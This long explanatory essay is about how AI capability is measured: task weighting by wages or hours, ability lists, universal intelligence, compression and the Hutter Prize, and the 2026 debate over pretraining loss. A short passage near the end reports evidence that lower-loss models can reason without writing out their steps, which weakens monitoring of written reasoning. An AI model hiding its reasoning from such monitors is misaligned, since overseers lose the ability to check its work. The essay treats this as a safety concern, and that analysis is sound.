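| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

The points come from narrower skills. General knowledge, for instance, has five parts worth 2% each, including history and common sense. Anyone can test a system by hand on a long list of specified tasks. Because there is no fixed set of questions, it is harder for developers to train for particular ones, but two testers may disagree about whether a system has passed.

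Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the abilities equally to favour breadth. The theory lists the abilities, but it doesn't imply that speed matters as much as reasoning. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) similarly distinguishes the theory, which comes from outside AI, from the later decisions about adapting the tests and weighting the results.

The way the list divides up abilities also affects the score. Three of the ten abilities are memory abilities, so memory has 30% of the weight, and it is where GPT-5 is weakest. If those three were averaged into one, the list would have eight abilities weighted at 12.5% each. GPT-5's score would rise from 57% to about 65%, but GPT-4's only from 27% to 29%.

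*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to taking a plain average because, in people, a severe weakness in one ability usually causes problems in others. The paper recalculates the score under a range of averaging rules, and the choice of rule can change the result greatly. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten results and takes the tenth root, would give both models zero because both score zero on storing long-term memories.

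### Asking workers which abilities they need

A measure can also weight abilities by their importance to people's jobs. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, surveyed 410 people in six types of job, including warehouse work, programming and hospitality. Each person chose the five most important activities in their job from a list of 18. For each activity, they imagined building a robot helper, picked the five mental abilities the robot would need most and divided 100 points among those abilities.

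The importance of an activity did not always match the time spent on it. Checking work ranked third in importance and took 10.2 hours a week, while using a computer ranked fifth and took 15.7. Weighting activities by hours would therefore give a different profile of the same jobs than weighting them by importance.

To measure the AI systems, the researchers had two language models rate the demands of 19,535 benchmark items, following the method of Zhou and colleagues. They estimated each system's level on eight groups of abilities from the items it got right. A system's suitability for an activity, S, is then

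log S = Σ w · c, summed over the abilities

where w is the ability's share of the workers' points and c is the logarithm of the system's level. Averaged over the six systems tested, c was about 4.0 for language, 2.0 for planning and 0.3 for object permanence, which means keeping track of things that are out of sight. An activity with weights of 60%, 30% and 10% on these abilities would have a log S of 2.4 + 0.6 + 0.03 = 3.03.

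Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most suitable system for all 18 activities. The systems ranked in nearly the same order for every activity because workers gave most of their points to the same few abilities, such as planning, language and memory. Making weak abilities count for more or less also changed the order little.

These scores rank systems but don't give the probability that one will succeed, because workers rated how important an ability was rather than how much of it the job required. The survey may also have missed some essential abilities. People rarely chose object permanence, perhaps because they use it without noticing, yet it was the systems' weakest ability. If its weight in the example were 30%, with language at 40%, log S would fall to 2.29 and S would fall by more than half. Weights based on what workers notice about their jobs may therefore be too low for the abilities machines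 lack.

### Work that gets no weight

Physical work is almost entirely missing from these measures. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index exclude it, METR's tasks are mostly software, and Hendrycks and colleagues leave out motor skills because they want to measure mental abilities. Prunty and colleagues surveyed warehouse and maintenance workers but tested the AI systems mainly on text, so their results are weak evidence of whether a system could do the physical part of those jobs. Scores based on wages give no weight to unpaid work, such as looking after one's own children.

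Weighting tasks by the hours people spend on them gives rare emergencies almost no weight. Suppose a control-room operator works 2,000 hours a year and spends one of them preventing an accident. That task would count for 0.05%, so a system that did everything else perfectly and always failed in an emergency would score 99.95%. An evaluator could instead weight tasks by the harm failure would cause, but would then need to estimate the harm from accidents that have mostly not happened.

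Tests also favour work that someone can specify in advance. Models did worse on GDPval when Patwardhan and colleagues gave them less context. The Remote Labor Index leaves out projects that require talking to people. METR has begun to include tasks that depend on judgement, and the early results are much weaker than those for software. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

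All the work-based samples come from jobs that people already do. Mazeika and colleagues looked beyond Upwork's categories for uncommon and emerging kinds of work, but they too used only projects that a professional had already completed. A task that nobody has done has no wage, completion time or human result for comparison.

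## Deciding between simple tasks and human tasks

Universal intelligence covers tasks that nobody has ever done, because it includes every environment a computer can run. A designer who wants that coverage has to accept weights based on program length. Weights based on human life are easier to defend, but they apply only to work people already do and abilities they already have.

### The case for simple tasks

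A population of programs doesn't depend on any list of jobs or school subjects, so in principle an examiner could use it to test a person, an octopus or a piece of software. Legg and Veness call universal intelligence "non-anthropocentric", or not centred on humans, because it is based on mathematics and computation rather than on imitating people. An octopus would score zero on GDPval, and we would learn nothing about its abilities from that score.

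Program lengths on a fixed reference machine also stay the same when the labour market changes, whereas a wage-weighted score can fall just because wages fell.

The third advantage is that an unfamiliar environment rewards learning more than stored knowledge, a distinction Chollet also makes. LeCun similarly argues in The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity* that a system shows real intelligence when it solves new problems without prior training.

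Goldfeder and colleagues add that measures centred on people leave out useful tasks that people can't do. They propose a target called "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which includes such tasks if they have utility. They would measure it by how fast a system learns. But they leave the definition of utility to others, so their proposal has no weights for the tasks.

### The case for human tasks

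A score on human tasks helps people make decisions. An automation rate of 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index suggests that Claude Fable 5.2 would complete about four in ten similar freelance projects acceptably. A universal intelligence score of 0.119, like the generalist's in the earlier example, wouldn't help anyone predict how well an agent would do on a particular project. But the index doesn't predict much about work unlike the projects it samples, as the wide gap between its results and GDPval's showed.

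People can also check the weights on human tasks against statistics. GDPval weights 44 occupations equally, and a critic who dislikes this can look up how many people work in each one and recalculate the score. There are no such statistics for deciding whether a weight of 2⁻⁴⁰ is too high for some environment.

Most short programs don't resemble any problem that people have. Legg and Veness expect a simple reference machine to emphasise small mathematical and logical problems, like the puzzles in some IQ tests. They also point out that practically any problem fits the framework, even writing an award-winning novel, but the environment for that task would have to include readers and a prize jury. If describing them took a million more bits than describing a puzzle, the novel would count for 2^1,000,000 times less than the puzzle.

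Human tasks can also offer two of the three advantages claimed for simple tasks. A statistician can keep using 2025 wages as weights for as long as comparisons with 2025 matter, so the weights can be as stable as program lengths. A test can also reward learning with tasks made for people, as ARC-AGI-3 does by giving players a game without instructions. The third advantage is that a population of programs applies to any system. Its value depends on whether anyone needs to compare systems that have few human tasks in common.

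### Reference machines that resemble the world

Perhaps a designer could keep the formula for universal intelligence but choose a reference machine on which realistic tasks have short descriptions. Legg and Veness note that a machine like the programming language Lisp would favour environments that are easy to describe with lists, while one like Prolog, whose programs are largely logical rules, would favour environments with a logical structure. A moderately complex machine might have three-dimensional space and elementary physics built in. A machine closely modelled on the real world would turn the measure into a "simulated version of reality", in which each challenge was as likely as it is in life.

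To build that last machine, the designer would have to know beforehand how often an agent meets each challenge. A challenge that makes up 1/8 of those the agent meets should have a 3-bit program, and one that makes up 1/1,024 should have a 10-bit program. The machine would then be a table of frequencies in another form. The designer would also have to choose whose frequencies to use, because an accountant, a delivery robot and a fish meet different challenges in the same world. If the designer chooses the accountant's, the measure is as centred on humans as GDPval. Goertzel's formula uses such frequencies openly, weighting environments and goals by how often an agent meets them.

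A machine with only space and physics built in still favours our world, but it is easier to defend as free of human bias, since people, robots and octopuses all live with the same physics. However, its short programs would produce falling balls and colliding blocks, while contracts and conversations would still need very long programs. Removing most of the human bias this way also removes most of the machine's relevance to human tasks.

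Hibbard, who proposes counting program length in an ordinary numerical language, also wants the agent's observations and actions to be numbers. An agent that has learned what to do at 20.1 degrees can then reasonably try the same thing at 20.2. It would have no reason to generalize this way from unstructured symbols, where "d" is no closer to "e" than to "q". Hibbard says that any definition of intelligence ultimately depends on intuitions we get from using our minds in the physical world.

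Hibbard's proposal is not free of human bias, and Hibbard doesn't claim that it is. People designed ordinary programming languages for their own purposes, and every function they built in shortens the programs for some environments. This bias is milder than the bias from weighting tasks by wages, but the scores are correspondingly less informative about work.

Legg and Veness suggest that the choice of machine would matter less if agents could practise on sample environments before the test. In their view, a very powerful agent such as AIXI would then score highly on any machine. They say the choice remains important for more limited agents, which include every existing system.

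### Is there one ability to measure?

All of this assumes that it makes sense to combine such different tasks in one score. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) describes two views on this. Intelligence realists believe that a single computational process underlies all intelligence, that science can discover it, and that we can rank systems by how closely they approximate it. Pluralists believe that there are many such processes, that each makes sense only in its own setting, and that ranking an ant against a person is therefore impossible or meaningless.

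Desert ants find their way home across featureless ground by keeping track of how far they have walked and in which directions. In a forest, an animal does better to remember landmarks. Realists argue that ants and people solve the same abstract problem, planning a path under uncertainty, in different ways. Pluralists answer that human observers impose the category "path planning" afterwards, and that ants and people have different problems because their bodies and surroundings differ.

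Oldenburg and colleagues point out that if pluralists count every strategy that works in its own setting as intelligent, they must also count every species that has survived, and the word no longer distinguishes anything. Pluralists would do better to talk about other properties, such as how dangerous one system is to another.

Oldenburg and colleagues count Legg and Hutter (2007) as realists, because a weighted sum over all environments implies that results in different environments are comparable. But people can add unlike things for a purpose without thinking they share an essence. A consumer price index, for example, weights the prices of bread, rent and haircuts by household spending. Similarly, a pluralist could accept a wage-weighted score as a summary of how much paid work a system can do, while denying that it measures intelligence. The pluralist objection is more serious for universal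 intelligence, because Legg and Hutter offer it as a definition of intelligence.

Most researchers are probably somewhere between the two positions. Oldenburg and colleagues mention that a researcher could believe in one universal process but test each ability separately, because no universal test is feasible yet.

### LeCun and Hassabis

In December 2025, LeCun said on a podcast that general intelligence does not exist and called the idea "complete BS". He argued that people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, which is highly specialised and only seems general to us. The Decoder reports that Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis argued that brains and large AI models called foundation models are approximately Turing machines, and that such systems could learn anything computable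 with enough time, memory and data.

Goldfeder and colleagues, including LeCun, answer that real brains have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. For example, fifty yes-or-no inputs can occur in 2⁵⁰ combinations, or about 1.1 × 10¹⁵. A rule that gives an arbitrary yes or no for each combination takes one bit per combination to write down, so a memory of 10¹⁵ bits (an illustrative figure) would be too small for almost all such rules.

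But this calculation counts every possible rule equally, as the No Free Lunch theorems do, and nearly all of these rules are patternless tables that nobody would want to learn. If it gave more weight to simple rules, or to rules that matter to people, the same brain could cover a much larger share of the total. The standard Hassabis uses, by contrast, is too easy to meet. Given unlimited time and memory, a brute-force search through all programs can also learn anything computable, so meeting that standard doesn't make brains special.

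They also argued about chess. LeCun said people are terrible at it because they don't have enough memory to search through the possible moves. Goldfeder and colleagues likewise say that the champion Magnus Carlsen is good only by human standards, since it isn't very hard to write a program that plays much better. Hassabis found it more remarkable that people invented chess, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

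These claims are compatible, because people can take up an unusually wide range of tasks and still do many of them badly compared with a machine. The argument is largely about which tasks "general" should cover and how much each should count. LeCun's position is a good reason not to treat human tasks as representative of all possible tasks, but someone who wants to know how well machines do human tasks can still test them on those tasks.

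### What Legg proposes now

Legg, who co-founded DeepMind after his work with Hutter on universal intelligence, has since proposed tests of AGI based on human tasks. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023 that a machine is AGI for practical purposes if people make some effort and can't find a cognitive task on which it falls below human performance. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* describes a stricter version, in which the system first has to pass tests of all the cognitive tasks that people typically do. Teams of people then spend months looking for weaknesses, with access to every detail of the system, and it qualifies only if they find none.

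This test has no weights, since a system that fails a single task fails the test. That avoids arguing about how much each task should count, but somebody still has to decide which tasks are typical. Legg has also described AGI as exceeding typical human performance on "virtually all" such tasks, which allows some failures without specifying how many. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent*, objects that this definition dramatically moves the goalposts from the one he and Legg had discussed publicly the year before.

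Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), with Legg again as last author, set out a more detailed plan in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. They divide human cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic, including perception, memory and metacognition (a system's knowledge of its own thinking). The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones. For each faculty, the system and a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school take a range of unpublished tests. The resulting profile gives the percentage of people the system outperforms on each faculty. A system above the median on all ten does at least as well as half the sample on each one.

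Burnell and colleagues don't use simplicity weights, and they don't combine the ten results into a total. But combining the tests within each faculty still involves weights. If eight memory tests concern facts and two concern past events, a plain average gives facts 80% of the weight in the memory score. Burnell and colleagues mention item response theory as a more sophisticated way to combine the tests.

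Percentiles also stop being useful once a system beats everyone in the sample, because a much stronger system would get the same result. Legg said on Google DeepMind's podcast that human intelligence is "absolutely not" the upper limit. He and Hutter still use universal intelligence as a theoretical guide for systems beyond the human level. Legg has therefore kept simplicity weights in theory but no longer uses them to measure progress towards AGI.

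### Matching the population to the purpose

That division makes sense. Simplicity weighting suits someone proving theorems about ideal agents, because they need an exactly defined population of tasks and don't need to run a test.

Forecasts of economic effects need tasks from the work in question, weighted by hours or wages. Weights that change with the labour market are an advantage here, provided the forecaster also publishes a series with fixed weights so that readers can tell a change in the system from a change in the economy. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing systems directly on the work they will do, and say that researchers still have to show how strengths in the ten faculties relate to performance on real tasks.

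The case for simple tasks is strongest when the purpose is to compare different kinds of minds, but the evidence so far is discouraging. When researchers gave people and a basic Q-learning program the same small generated environments, the people did no better than the program. A machine with built-in physics might be fairer to animals and robots, which have to deal with physical objects. Reporting results from several populations would still be safer than ranking a person, an octopus and a language model on one scale.

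Neither kind of average works well for safety thresholds. If ten of a benchmark's 1,000 tasks involve breaking into computer networks, a system that goes from failing all ten to passing all ten gains only one percentage point. Weighting tasks by wages leaves out criminal hacking, which doesn't appear in wage statistics, and weighting them by simplicity gives it little weight, because a realistic network takes a long program to describe. To find out whether a system has crossed a dangerous threshold, an evaluator needs a separate population of harmful tasks, with a limit for each serious kind of harm.

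According to Oldenburg and colleagues, realists tend to favour rules based on a system's general capability, while pluralists prefer rules for each application. A list of known dangers fits the pluralist approach, but it omits dangers nobody has thought of. A system that learns quickly may also acquire a listed ability after it has passed the test. A regulator could use a broad measure of learning to decide which systems to examine more closely and how often to repeat the tests for listed abilities.

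## Using prediction loss as a general measure

Developers train a language model to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text, and they routinely measure its prediction loss on text it has not seen. This measure does not require a list of occupations or abilities. Some researchers think it reflects general capability, because people write about nearly every kind of problem they face.

### Predicting and compressing

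A language model gives a probability to each possible next token. A code based on these probabilities can store the token that actually comes next in log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the probability the model gave it. For example, four tokens with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 can have the codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111, which appeared earlier with Kraft's inequality. Each halving of the probability makes the codeword one bit longer.

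Suppose a model gave the next four tokens of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/2. The losses are 1, 2, 3 and 1 bits, for a total of 7 bits, or 1.75 per token. The perplexity is 2 to the power 1.75, or about 3.4. On average, the model did as well as if it had chosen between 3.4 equally likely tokens each time.

Most probabilities aren't exact powers of 1/2, so compressors use arithmetic coding, which *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss et al., 2023) explains step by step. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible first tokens in proportion to their probabilities. It keeps the part for the actual token, divides that part among the possible second tokens, and so on. In the example, the final interval has a width of 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/8 × 1/2 = 1/128, and a binary number of eight digits is enough to identify it. A receiver with the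 same model can repeat the divisions and recover the text exactly.

Any compressor can be used as a predictor. If one continuation of a text makes the compressed file 3 bits longer and another makes it 5 bits longer, we can treat the first as four times as likely.

Perplexity is hard to compare between models that cut text into different tokens. According to *Parameter Golf* (2026), which describes a contest for small language models, tokens average about 2.4 bytes with a vocabulary of 1,024 and 3.7 bytes with a vocabulary of 8,192. Two models with these vocabularies that compress text to one bit per byte would have perplexities of 5.3 and 13. Researchers therefore usually compare models by bits per byte or per character.

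Even bits per byte can favor one tokenizer over another. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) shows this with untrained models that assign every token the same probability. With the vocabularies above, such models would score 10/2.4 = 4.2 and 13/3.7 = 3.5 bits per byte, so the second would look better even though neither has learned anything.

### Solomonoff's bound

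The theoretical ideal is Solomonoff induction, the weighted mixture of every program's predictions. Let q be any one of those programs, with a length of ℓ bits, and let S be the mixture. Since q has a weight of 2 to the power −ℓ in the mixture, the probability that S gives to a text x is at least that share of the probability q gives it:

S(x) ≥ 2^(−ℓ) · q(x)

In bits, this becomes

log₂(1/S(x)) ≤ log₂(1/q(x)) + ℓ

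The mixture therefore uses at most ℓ bits more than q, however long the text is. If q is the true source of the text and ℓ is 1,000, the excess over a million tokens averages at most 0.001 bits per token.

Solomonoff induction predicts nearly as well as possible on every source that a program can describe, which is a good reason to think of prediction as a general skill. But no computer can run it, and its performance guarantee doesn't apply to any particular neural network. No compressor can shrink every file either, because most strings have no pattern, so someone has to choose the text for the test.

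### Each token as a small task

The practical argument for using prediction loss is that ordinary text contains many kinds of problems. Predicting the next word well may require recalling the capital of Peru, finishing a multiplication or working out who committed a murder.

*Human Knowledge Compression Contest*, the Hutter Prize's question-and-answer page about its contest to compress part of Wikipedia, gives an example passage about document formats with twelve words missing. Someone who knew no English could fill in "HTML" and "XML" before "documents" by copying an earlier phrase. Filling in "two" before a list of two items takes some English and the idea of counting. Only a reader who knew the subject would be likely to supply "SGML", the name of an older format.

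Each token is then a small task, and the performance rule is the model's loss on that token, in bits. Each kind of problem is weighted by its share of the tokens in the corpus, or collection of text. Suppose that 90% of a corpus is news, at 2 bits per token, and 10% is computer code, at 1 bit. The average loss is 1.9 bits per token. Halving the loss on code would lower the average to 1.85, but so would cutting the loss on news by less than 3%.

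Prediction loss weights tasks by how much people write about them, rather than by how much people pay for them, as wages do. Nobody has to list the tasks, but whoever assembles the corpus still decides how much of it is code, and physical work appears only as descriptions.

### Mahoney's test and the Hutter Prize

Mahoney (1999), in *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence*, proposed text compression as a test of AI. He argued that compressing text as well as possible is harder than passing the Turing test, in which a judge talks by text with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. A machine that knew exactly how likely a person was to give each reply could pass by choosing its replies with the same probabilities. Compression also gives a score rather than just a pass or a fail. Mahoney (2009), in *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark*, added that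 solving compression would be equivalent to solving speech recognition and translation.

The test also seemed to have a human standard. In 1950 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated from people's guesses that written English contains between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. Mahoney's page *Ph.D. Dissertation Status* cited this as a sign that AI was close to being solved, and estimated that a solution would need 10⁸ to 10¹⁰ characters of training text.

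Marcus Hutter began paying prizes in 2006 for compressing the first 100 million bytes of an English Wikipedia file. Mahoney's program set the baseline at 1.466 bits per character. When Alexander Rhatushnyak reached 1.319 in 2007, Baldrson's Slashdot post *Text Compressor 1% Away From AI Threshold* suggested that the next winner would probably reach human performance. The next winning entry, in 2009, needed only 1.278 bits, and the one after that 1.225, yet both were just file compressors. They may have passed the human level partly because Shannon's readers were predicting text from a book, while the Wikipedia file contains repetitive formatting codes.

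The contest now uses a billion-byte file. The Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge* lists a record of 110,793,128 bytes, or 0.89 bits per character, which Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll set in September 2024. The total includes the decompression program, since otherwise a contestant could hide the whole file inside it. This rules out large trained networks, which may be bigger than the file. Contestants can use a network that starts untrained and learns as it compresses, because only its short code counts toward the total, but the strongest networks of this kind are too slow for the time limit of about 50 hours.

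Fraser (2026), in *The Hutter Prize*, suspects that recent entries are too closely tailored to the one file the prize uses, and asks whether a better compressor is more intelligent. Ben Goertzel, signing as Ben G (2007) on a mailing list, accepted extraordinary compression as a test for advanced AI, but he compared improving existing compressors step by step to trying to reach the moon with better pogo sticks.

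Compression also doesn't test whether a system can act. Legg and Hutter reported the criticism that a powerful compressor might not easily become a general-purpose AI. They criticised the C-test for a similar reason, saying that success in the real world takes more than being an "insightful spectator". The Hutter Prize page responds that predicting the environment well is key to acting well, and that decision theory explains how to turn good predictions into good actions.

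AIXI works this way, so the reply is sound in theory. In practice, predicting what each chess move would lead to is not enough to find the best one, because there are too many sequences of moves to check. An agent also has to explore, which a compressor never does. A low loss is therefore evidence that a system has knowledge an agent could use, but weaker evidence that the system can use it.

### Compressing images and speech

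If learning to predict text produces a general skill, it should help with data that isn't text. Delétang and colleagues tested this with Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind language model trained mainly on text. They converted a gigabyte of greyscale image patches and a gigabyte of recorded speech into bytes and gave them to the model in 2,048-byte pieces. The table shows the compressed size as a percentage of the original.

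| | Images | Speech | Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla 70B | 48.0% | 21.0% | 8.3% |
| Best result for PNG, an image format | 58.5% | 32.2% | 42.9% |
| Best result for FLAC, an audio format | 60.9% | 30.3% | 88.9% |
| Best result for gzip | 68.6% | 36.4% | 32.3% |
| Chinchilla 70B, counting the model's own size | 14,048% | 14,021% | 14,008% |

These figures come from the paper's table of results. Its abstract gives Chinchilla even better ones, of 43.4% for images and 16.4% for speech.

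Chinchilla compressed images and speech more than formats designed for images and sound did, apparently by picking up the patterns in each piece as it went along. Neural networks don't do this automatically, since a small one trained only on Wikipedia made the images more than twice as large. Chinchilla's results for images and speech are better evidence of a general skill than its result for text, because the text came from Wikipedia, which was in its training data.

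The last row counts the model as part of the compressed file. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters, which take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, or 140 times the data. At the same compression rates, it would beat gzip only on more than about 580 gigabytes of text.

A compression score needs to include the model's size only if nothing else prevents the model from memorising the text. The Hutter Prize has to include it because everyone knows the file in advance. If the text is newer than the model, the model can't have memorised it, so the model's size matters for efficiency but not for judging whether it predicts well.

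### Loss and benchmark scores

In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) checked whether models that compress better also do better on benchmarks. They tested 31 public models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematics. For each area they collected about 100 million characters of recent text, taken respectively from web pages, GitHub code and mathematics papers.

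The average benchmark score had a correlation of −0.93 with bits per character, and about −0.95 within each area. The correlations are negative because fewer bits are better. A straight line predicted the overall averages with a typical error of about three percentage points. Models with unusual designs also fell close to the line.

This is strong evidence that loss tracks the average score, but size and training probably explain much of the relationship. The models ranged from about one billion to 72 billion parameters, and larger models tend to be better at both predicting text and answering questions. Huang and colleagues left the Qwen models out of the fit for mathematics because those models had probably seen benchmark questions in training.

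The correlation also depended on the choice of text. It was much weaker when the researchers compared mathematics scores with the compression of general web pages, or knowledge scores with the compression of code. They tested only base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions, because that later training makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text.

### Does the relation still hold?

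Studies from 2025 and 2026 mostly confirm the relation between loss and task performance for averages over several tasks, if the models learned from the same data and differ widely in loss. The relation is much less reliable for single tasks or for models with similar losses. Almost all of this work uses small or openly available models, so it is weaker evidence about the largest commercial ones.

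*LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of models saved during training. Models with the same training data and a similar loss performed about equally well on other tests, even when their designs were very different. Changing the training data changed the relationship between loss and performance on those tests. The tests measured loss on the correct answers, which varies more smoothly than the share of questions a model gets right.

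*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) found a similar pattern for average accuracy on five benchmarks. Models of several sizes, trained with different ways of stretching a limited supply of text, all fell on a single curve. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, call this the "perplexity-capability correspondence" and rely on it to draw conclusions from experiments with small models.

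The linear relationship has not held up as well. In *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025) repeated the coding comparison with newer models and at first found no clear correlation. Some models were failing because they formatted their answers badly. One model left 136 answers empty on a single benchmark, but just one answer empty after brief training on the expected format. With this training and a wider range of tasks, bits per character had a correlation of −0.956 with the logarithm of the score. Each equal drop in bits per character therefore multiplied the score by the same factor instead of adding the same number of points.

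Scores on single tasks are less predictable. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores improved smoothly as loss fell on only 18 (39%). On others, scores jumped suddenly, showed no trend or got worse. Changing the text used to measure loss could also reverse a comparison between training datasets. On one question-answering test, RedPajama looked better than C4 when the researchers measured loss on web text, but worse when they measured it on code.

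Later training can change the order too. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compared five groups of models before and after further training on reasoning problems. In three of the groups, some models that started with a lower loss ended up with lower scores.

Small differences in loss predict benchmark scores poorly, even without further training. Schaeffer and Koyejo compared 85 versions of one network, trained on the same documents but with the text split into tokens differently. Correlations between bits per byte and scores on four benchmarks ranged from +0.02 to −0.30, so loss explained less than a tenth of the variation in scores on any benchmark. However, the scores varied only 1.2 to 2.4 times as much as they would have between repeated runs of the same model, so even a good predictor would have looked weak.

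Schaeffer and Koyejo also give a reason that has nothing to do with noise. On a multiple-choice question, part of a model's loss on the correct answer depends on how likely the model was to reply with any of the listed options, and the rest depends on how much of that probability went to the correct one. Suppose one model gives the four options a total probability of 1/8, with half of that on the correct option and the rest split equally among the other three. Its loss on the correct answer is 3 + 1 = 4 bits, and it answers correctly. A second model gives the options a total probability of 1/2, but only a quarter of that is on the correct option, and a wrong option has more. Its loss on the correct answer is 1 + 2 = 3 bits, which is lower than the first model's, but it gets the question wrong.

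## Where prediction loss and capability come apart

Until late 2026, researchers outside the leading companies could compare loss with capability mostly in small or openly available models. On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he proposed using loss to compare models from different developers and to inform shared safety standards. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied twelve days later with his company's curve and three objections.

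### OpenAI's loss curve

OpenAI tested 13 base models on the same text, which came from its own codebase and wasn't in the training data. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model with a loss of about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics.

These losses use natural logarithms, so they are in nats per token (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A loss of 0.99 corresponds to a perplexity of 2.7, and a loss of 0.76 to a perplexity of 2.1. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at losses of about 0.68 to 0.70 (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). That range is about one bit (0.693 nats) per token, which is a perplexity of about 2.

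Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the curve for METR, leaving out an internal OpenAI model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the old rate and less than one at the new rate. The ratio depends on how one fits the lines. METR now gives a range of four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

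There is a good case for watching loss, because developers can keep measuring it on the same text for years, while they have to keep replacing benchmarks as models reach the top score. Pachocki also points out that nobody may be testing for the next important capabilities yet, and loss can give some warning of them without anyone having to list them first. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after this stage of training.

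Loss also seems to track how well a model can reason without writing anything out, which matters for safety because companies monitor their models partly by reading their written reasoning. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), which Pachocki co-wrote, found that this ability is stronger in models with a lower base loss, and draganover (2026) collects further evidence for this in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*.

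### Speeding up at different times

Improvements in loss and general capability have not sped up together, as they should have if loss measured general capability. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024. The loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed in that period. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses although almost three years separate them. When loss did start to fall quickly in 2026, there was no matching change in Epoch AI's index or METR's measure.

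Three METR researchers suggested an explanation on December 5, in a note that METR describes as less thoroughly reviewed than its reports. As Techkoll summarises it, models differ in how well they predict the next token and in how well they use a long series of tokens to work through a problem. Both indices let a model write as much as it needs, so improving at either can raise its score.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the index rises by 16 points in each of two years. In the first year, 14 points come from better use of long answers and 2 from better prediction. In the second, the figures are 6 and 10. The loss curve would then bend sharply while the index kept rising at the same rate. This fits the data, but it requires one kind of progress to slow down just as the other speeds up. That could happen if a company moved staff and computing power from one to the other. The indices may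 also have become less sensitive as models approach the top scores on their benchmarks.

### What later training adds

After a model has learned to predict text, developers use reinforcement learning to improve it. The model attempts problems, gets a reward for good answers and becomes more likely to repeat what worked. It may learn to write out intermediate steps, check its work and try again after a mistake.

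Base-model loss can't reflect any of this, because it measures the model before reinforcement learning begins. It also gives the model no chance to write out intermediate steps. If the text contains "47 × 83 =", the base model has to predict the answer immediately. After further training, the same model might first write that 47 × 80 is 3,760 and 47 × 3 is 141, then add them to get 3,901. Pachocki accepts that written reasoning doesn't lower a model's perplexity.

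Kaplan compares losses with scores on Anthropic's own capability index. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists the figures for four OpenAI models:

| Model | Loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models, and the other three are about equal. But o3 scores 12 points more than GPT-4.5 and 22 more than GPT-4o, which has practically the same loss as o3. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that 22-point gain to reinforcement learning. The gaps are smaller among Anthropic's models, where Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet score 130, 133 and 140 with nearly equal losses.

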